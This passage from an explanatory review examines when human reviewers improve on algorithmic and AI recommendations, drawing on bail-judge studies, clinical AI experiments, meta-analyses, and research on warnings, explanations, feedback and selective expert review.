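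Even people who are trying to find something miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which participants searched for a visual target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Targets are even rarer in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where they appear in well below 1 percent of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

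Some of these extra misses are sensible, because the rarer targets are, the more evidence people should require before reporting one. People who seldom find anything might also stop looking too soon, although *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that explanation for searches in moving displays.

Attempts to solve the problem also suggest that haste is not the main cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. People did not find more rare targets when they were made to respond more slowly or when they searched in pairs. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. But this also increased false alarms, as we would expect if it mainly made people more willing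 to say they saw a target.

These participants were searching pictures, not reviewing an algorithm, so the result may not apply to reviewers. If it does, a test in which half of the recommendations are wrong will understate the share of errors that reviewers miss in practice. Suppose reviewers miss 7 percent of errors in the test, and then review 10,000 recommendations from an algorithm that is wrong 1 percent of the time. At the test's rate they would miss 7 of the 100 errors, but they might miss 30. This assumes the errors are as easy to see as those in the test, but the false face matches that passed stricter thresholds were harder for people to recognize.

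### Who gets the blame?

A reviewer may also reject good advice, or follow bad advice, to avoid blame if things go wrong. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime. The mistake of jailing someone who would have behaved well stays hidden, because we only observe how people behave if they are released (the "selective labels" problem). *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a defendant in Kentucky who could not pay $7,500 in bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial. There is no way to find out whether jailing the defendant prevented anything.

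Albright used a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. Court officers scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a 12-question checklist. They could then tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low (up to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the scoring. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason as short as "flight risk".

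After this law, lenient decisions, meaning those without money bail, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent among defendants with low or moderate risk. There was no similar increase for high-risk defendants. The risk levels were already available before the law, so the rise suggests that recommendations do more than tell judges about risk.

Albright also compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. Those below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterward, a difference of 6.2 points. Some of this increase could have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. To estimate how often judges had already considered it, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The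 label had 80 percent as much influence there before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using it in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation itself added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. This is an increase of 30 to 40 percent over the 16 percent rate of lenient decisions among defendants just above the cutoff.

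Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the judge's liability for a visible mistake. In a simplified version of the model, a judge requires money bail if

p × M > q × D.

Here p is the chance that the defendant will commit misconduct if released, and M is the blame the judge would then face. q is the chance that the defendant cannot pay and stays in jail, and D is the harm to the judge from jailing someone, such as criticism. Suppose q is 50 percent, D is 2 and M is 10. The judge then requires bail whenever the risk of misconduct is above 10 percent. If a recommendation to be lenient cuts M to 5, because the judge can shift some of the blame to the legislature, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now avoids money bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

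The court records do not measure blame, so judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid the nuisance of giving reasons. The study also does not test whether the additional lenient decisions were correct. But it shows that a recommendation can change decisions without giving the reviewer new information about the case. A wrong recommendation can do this too. Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that when calculation mistakes made recommended sentences too high or too low, the mistaken recommendations influenced the sentences judges gave.

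The admissions officers in the study by Lee and colleagues hardly reacted to the scores, perhaps partly because they had no recommendation to blame if they admitted a weak student.

Kentucky judges varied in how they responded to the law. Lee and colleagues report that judges overrode the recommendation to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. In an earlier version of the Kentucky analysis, the law increased the rate of lenient decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk had received lenient decisions at similar rates.

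Most of this new gap came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. They may have expected less political protection in racially mixed counties, but the data cannot confirm this. A gap between judges would explain why another study of the same law found no change in racial disparities when it compared defendants within the same courts.

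Fear of blame can also make judges follow harsh advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) compared bail judges who were up for reelection with judges who were not. Just before a competitive election, those up for reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to their usual decisions soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the researchers concluded that such public scrutiny does not make judges use an algorithm more effectively.

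The finding about misconduct is less certain than the one about the judges' behavior. Angelova and colleagues had data on 38,953 hearings, but only 17 of the 55 judges faced reelection, and the algorithm recommended detention in only 20 percent of cases. If judges released 10 percentage points fewer of these high-risk defendants, they would detain an additional 2 percent of all defendants. If 30 percent of those additional detainees would have committed misconduct when released, the overall rate would fall by only 0.6 points, a change the researchers could easily have missed. Still, it is hard to explain the timing by anything the judges had learned about defendants. Albright suggests that fear of blame might also explain why some bail judges became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

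### Mistakes that people and algorithms share

Even a careful reviewer with nothing to fear can miss an error when the same facts mislead both the reviewer and the algorithm. If a defendant's clean record makes the algorithm wrongly predict good behavior, a judge who relies on that record will probably make the same mistake. How much a reviewer can help therefore depends on both how many cases they get wrong and which ones.

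In a hypothetical example, an algorithm gets 200 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases wrong. Two reviewers would also each get 200 wrong if they worked alone. One reviewer's errors are independent of the algorithm's, while the other's tend to fall on the same cases. Both override the algorithm only when they disagree with it and feel confident. They feel confident in three-quarters of the disagreements where they are right and in a quarter of those where they are wrong.

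| Number of cases | Reviewer with independent errors | Reviewer with overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and algorithm both wrong | 40 | 120 |
| Only the algorithm wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Only the reviewer wrong | 160 | 80 |
| Errors corrected | 120 | 60 |
| New errors added | 40 | 20 |
| Errors after review | 120 | 160 |

Both reviewers improve on the algorithm, but the one with independent errors removes twice as many errors overall.

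An employer who judged reviewers by how often they agreed with the algorithm could easily pick the wrong one. The reviewer whose errors overlap with the algorithm's agrees with it in 840 cases, compared with 680 for the reviewer whose errors are independent. But when the first reviewer agrees with the algorithm, both are wrong 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the second.

No experiment in this literature has varied the overlap while holding reviewers' accuracy constant, so the size of its effect in practice is unknown. The study by Angelova and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that overlap matters, because the stronger bail judges had private information that gave them a chance to be right where the algorithm was wrong. Overlap can also mislead reviewers who do not recognize it, as when radiologists treated the same shadow as two pieces of evidence.

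### Too much trust and too little

Researchers often attribute missed errors to automation bias and rejected good advice to algorithm aversion. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots using automated cockpit systems. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even when it did better than the human alternative. Lee and colleagues mention evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which laypeople give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

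The same person can show both tendencies. A doctor who has seen hundreds of correct results may accept a wrong one without much thought, and after learning of the mistake may start to reject correct ones. In signal detection terms, the doctor's threshold for overriding went from too high to too low.

A reviewer with a fixed threshold can also make both kinds of mistake. If wrong recommendations look much like correct ones, any threshold will let some errors through and reject some good advice. The recruiters with the 85 percent AI in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* seem to have missed about half of its errors while overturning about a fifth of its correct recommendations. They had trouble telling when to trust the AI, so too much or too little trust alone doesn't explain their mistakes.

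This is why telling people to be more skeptical, or more trusting, often helps less than expected. The following table describes a reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.8, about what those recruiters' figures imply. The algorithm is wrong in 150 of 1,000 cases.

| Reviewer's trust in the algorithm | Errors caught | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 9% | 184 |
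| Medium | 50% | 21% | 255 |
| Low | 70% | 39% | 377 |

A warning about automation bias might move a reviewer from high trust to low trust. The reviewer would then catch more than twice as many errors, but the total number of errors would also double because the reviewer would overturn many more correct recommendations. Anyone who counted only catches would think the warning had worked. Encouraging the reviewer to trust the algorithm would reduce the total, but even with high trust it would be more than the 150 errors the algorithm makes alone.

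In Dell'Acqua's model, by contrast, underestimating the algorithm never makes decisions worse, because a suspicious recruiter checks more applications and checking always reveals the right answer. That conclusion weakens as checking becomes less reliable.

To catch more errors without rejecting more good advice, reviewers need to get better at telling the two apart. Visual-search research suggests that practice with feedback can help, at least for familiar kinds of error. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) mixed extra trials with known targets into a search task and told participants afterward whether they had been right. Participants then missed fewer of the rare targets. Eye tracking showed that the extra trials drew their attention toward features of the targets they had practiced on. They did not inspect more items or become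 more willing to report a target. But the benefit for each target depended on how often it had appeared in the extra trials, so practice with one kind of error may do little to help reviewers notice another.

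## When does human review help?

Pooled experiments suggest that an AI's advice usually improves people's decisions, but that people seldom improve on an AI that is better than they are. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. In over 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so these results are mostly about review.

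The average combines two opposite results. The two together beat people alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team tested the same kind of AI advice on several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both. People working alone were right about 55 percent of the reviews, and with the AI they reached 69 percent, which was still less than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from what people knew about hotel reviews and birds.

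This evidence is correlational, and tasks people are good at may differ from other tasks in many ways. The researchers also found losses in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and an apparent gain in tasks where they created something, such as text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be due to chance, and most reviewers of algorithmic decisions choose among fixed options anyway.

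Later reviews have not overturned these results. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviewed 44 articles on experts and concluded that an expert and an AI together beat either alone only when both perform at similar, high levels. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten published studies of clinicians using language models that qualified. Just two of them measured diagnostic accuracy in a comparable way, too few to tell a large gain from a large loss. Clinicians with a model did not always beat the model alone. Pooling such studies is also hard because researchers define effectiveness inconsistently, as *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues) found in 140 healthcare studies.

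### Catching more errors is not enough

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, worked out when a person using an AI is more accurate than either would be alone. Assuming people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, they beat the AI only if their overrides are right more often than wrong. They beat their own unaided accuracy only if their switches to the AI's answer are right more often than wrong. If the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, the condition on overrides is enough, because anyone who beats the AI also beats their own unaided accuracy.

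The researchers checked these conditions against seven studies in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then decided. The catch rates (h) and wrongful override rates (f) in the table below come from the studies' counts.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Wrong advice caught (h) | Correct advice overturned (f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 66% | 20% |
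| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 29% | 17% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 86% | 11% |
| Bowel videos, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 49% | 16% |
| Small-bowel videos, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 39% | 10% |
| Bowel videos, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 10% |
| Bowel videos, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 42% | 5% |

The radiologists reading knee scans caught two-thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions caught only 42 percent of their AI's errors but did better than it, because they rarely overturned correct advice and their AI was wrong more often than the one used for knee scans. As in the pooled experiments, clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone only where the clinicians were at least slightly better than the AI.

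Campagner and colleagues' counts suggest that clinicians in the four failures accepted too few of the AI's corrections. Clinicians who had the wrong answer kept it against correct advice 59 to 84 percent of the time. Those who had the right answer kept it against wrong advice 85 to 91 percent of the time, which does not support the paper's own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

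A good remedy should therefore increase catches without also increasing wrongful overrides.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is to tell people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments on a fictitious disease. Participants decided whether a patient was ill by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a tissue sample. They classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong about 10 of them, all of the same kind, with a 60–40 split between the two colors. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had picked up its bias.

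The first experiment involved 175 university students. The researchers told some of them that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80 percent were correct, and gave the rest no figure. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, one group read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes, and the other did not. The third repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but received no advice.

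| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors when the AI's advice was wrong | Errors on such samples afterward, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
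| 3 | General warning, no AI at any point | 4% (no advice) | 6% |

In the first experiment, students told that the AI was "20 percent wrong" made clearly fewer errors than students told nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The difference between them and students told that it was "80 percent correct" could be due to chance, so the experiment only weakly supports the advice to state error rates instead of accuracy. Students told nothing estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent, close to the true 17 percent, and followed its bad advice anyway.

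The general warning worked in the second experiment, but in the third, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was giving advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that it still protected people afterward, because unwarned participants differed significantly from those who had never used the AI, while warned participants did not. This evidence is indirect, and the direct comparison between warned and unwarned participants was not significant either.

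Warnings did not noticeably lead participants to override correct advice more often. Participants in every group with AI advice misclassified at most about 2 percent of the samples on which the advice was right. But the task was easy enough that people made few mistakes without AI. Where wrong advice is hard to recognize, a warning may mostly make reviewers more suspicious of all advice. A warning may also have no effect, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment with discriminatory advice.

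### Explanations

Explaining an AI's advice, which many designers hope will help reviewers spot errors, seems to improve performance only slightly. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of randomized experiments, compared people who received advice with an explanation to people who received only the advice. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations. The gain was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but only 0.05 in the most rigorous studies, where it could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no clear difference, whether it listed the most influential facts, showed similar cases, or described what would have changed the answer.

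An explanation describes how the AI reached its answer, and the reasons for a wrong answer can look reasonable. If a risk tool cites two missed court dates, that reason looks equally good for a defendant who will miss the next one and for one who has since found a stable home. The explanation may then make reviewers accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong, which lowers both h and f. As with any increase in trust, the total number of errors can fall even though reviewers catch fewer of the AI's errors.

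Showing how a model works can also distract people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people to estimate apartment prices using a statistical model. Those who could see the model's inner workings were less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations did better in the microloan field experiment, where evaluators with detailed files could check the algorithm's reasons against other facts.

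### Judging first and stopping to think

A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the recommendation has something to compare it with. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomized trial in which 70 clinicians diagnosed cases with a customized version of GPT. Some saw the AI's opinion first, and others gave their own first. The AI also summarized where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI went first, 82 percent when they went first, and 75 percent with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

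The earlier experiments by Agudo and colleagues and by Green and Chen found modest benefits when people made their own judgment before seeing the algorithm's advice. But committing to an answer may make people less likely to change it, whether it is right or wrong. The seven clinical studies cannot show how much this keeps reviewers from correcting their own mistakes, because they had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

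In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran a randomized experiment on several ways of forcing people to reflect, such as making them wait for the AI's advice or decide before seeing it. With these designs, people followed wrong advice less often than when they simply received advice with an explanation. They also gave the least favorable ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance most, so reviewers in a workplace may look for ways around them.

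### Feedback and informative confidence

Reviewers rarely learn whether their overrides were right, and neither do participants in most experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants learned the correct answers as they went along.

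With feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of people or AI alone (+0.12). Without it, they did worse (−0.17). The gap was much wider when participants also saw explanations, at +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. One plausible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. But the positive figures are uncertain, only 24 of the 370 results combined feedback with explanations, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random.

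Green and Chen compared the same task with and without feedback and found that feedback made people less accurate. Feedback should help more when the right answer is definite, as in an X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis, than when chance has a large influence, as in whether a defendant misses court.

An AI can also display its confidence in each answer. Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence made no significant difference on average, but a confidence figure helps only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this experimentally with AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure was the probability that an AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. When this probability was higher,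 people more often did better than both the AI and their own first answers. An increase from 50 to 70 percent corresponded to a gain of about 4 percentage points in accuracy relative to the better of the two. Developers can measure this probability before any reviewer sees the system.

### Who should have the power to override?

An institution could also let only some reviewers override the algorithm. This could help because some people are consistently better at overriding, as the stronger bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city were. That evidence is correlational, since the court did not take the power to override away from weaker judges.

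Seniority is a poor substitute for a track record of overrides, since experience did not reliably predict which judges were stronger or which radiologists benefited from AI. But a useful record takes a long time to build. Suppose 60 percent of a reviewer's overrides are right. After 50 overrides, the observed rate could easily fall anywhere from 46 to 74 percent by chance, so the reviewer could look excellent or worse than a coin flip. After 400, the range narrows to about 55 to 65 percent. The institution also needs to know how the overridden cases turned out, which selective labels often prevent.

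### Do the experts know anything the algorithm doesn't?

Before deciding who may override the algorithm, an institution can test whether its experts have useful information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that takes pairs of past cases the algorithm cannot distinguish and checks whether experts can tell them apart.

Suppose a doctor admits one of two patients who have the same recorded age, blood pressure and test results, and only one of the two turns out to need hospital care. An algorithm that uses only those records can't tell which patient to admit. A doctor with no other information would pick the right one about half the time. If a doctor picked the right patient in 65 of 100 such pairs, the result would be hard to explain by luck, because guessing would do that well only about twice in a thousand attempts.

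The general version works for any kind of prediction. Let X be the recorded facts, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. The hypothesis under test is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X,

which means that once we know the recorded facts, the expert's prediction tells us nothing more about the outcome. The researchers pair up cases with the most similar X, then swap the expert's two predictions within each pair with a probability of one half. They repeat this many times and calculate the expert's total error after each round of swaps. If the expert has no private information, the real predictions should do no better than the swapped ones. If the real predictions beat nearly all of the swapped versions, the expert must know something that X leaves out.

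Experts can be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still have something to add, as some loan officers do. Alur and colleagues found evidence of this among emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but their decisions contained information that the score lacked.

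Real cases are rarely identical, so in this test an expert may seem to have private information when they have only noticed a small difference in the recorded facts. The result is also a correlation in past decisions, so it shows that physicians know something useful, but not that they would use it well when overruling the score. They might add more noise than information. A negative result is more decisive if the test has enough cases, because reviewers without private information can only help by reading the recorded facts better than the algorithm does.

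### Reviewing selected cases

Experts may improve predictions only in some cases. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) extends the test to identify those cases. The method groups cases that no practical algorithm can distinguish, then checks whether expert judgments still predict the outcome within each group. The final prediction uses the expert's judgment in groups where they do and relies on the algorithm in the rest. In an X-ray task, human judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) develops the same approach for cases that are effectively identical for prediction, since exact matches are rare.

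The choice of which cases to review can matter a lot. In a hypothetical example, an algorithm is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. In 300 of the cases, the reviewer has useful information the algorithm lacks, catches 60 percent of errors and overturns 5 percent of correct recommendations. In the other 700, the reviewer has only the algorithm's data, catches 30 percent of errors and overturns 10 percent of correct recommendations.

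| Cases | Errors before review | Errors caught | New errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 with private information | 60 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 700 without it | 40 | 12 | 66 | 94 |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 48 | 78 | 130 |

Reviewing everything raises the number of errors from 100 to 130. Reviewing only the 300 lowers it to 76, with 36 remaining after review and 40 in the cases nobody checks. The reviewer catches 36 errors instead of 48, with less than a third of the work. Cutting the workload would not be enough by itself, because reviewing 300 cases picked at random would leave about 109 errors.

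The reviewer might do even better with the selected cases, because a fifth of those recommendations are wrong and errors are easier to miss when they are rare. But the institution has to accept that no one will look for 40 of the errors, and it has to recheck its selection whenever the algorithm or the mix of cases changes.

Field evidence suggests which cases might benefit from human review. Suppliers' overrides helped when little public information existed about the customer, and child-protection workers could see correct records that the software had misread. The first result comes from a subgroup of a randomized experiment and the second from an accidental software error, so neither directly tests sending reviewers selected cases. For the X-ray result, researchers used a formula to combine existing predictions.

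A formula can also combine human and AI judgments in every case, without giving either the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two made different errors that partly canceled out. This is good evidence that people have something to contribute, but a hospital would need doctors to make independent diagnoses first, which takes more of their time than checking an AI's answer.

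### When the reviewer makes advice more persuasive

Review can also help without improving accuracy. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, studied investment advice at a large German savings bank. Bankers who had the final say changed the AI's advice, but its average quality stayed about the same. The researchers then randomly assigned customers to receive either the AI's advice or advice that a banker and the AI had produced together. Customers followed the joint advice more closely, especially for risky investments, and earned more as a result.

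A further experiment suggested that the banker's involvement made customers more comfortable with the advice without making them think it was better. Customers benefited because the advice was good, and the same trust in the banker would have cost them money if it had been bad.
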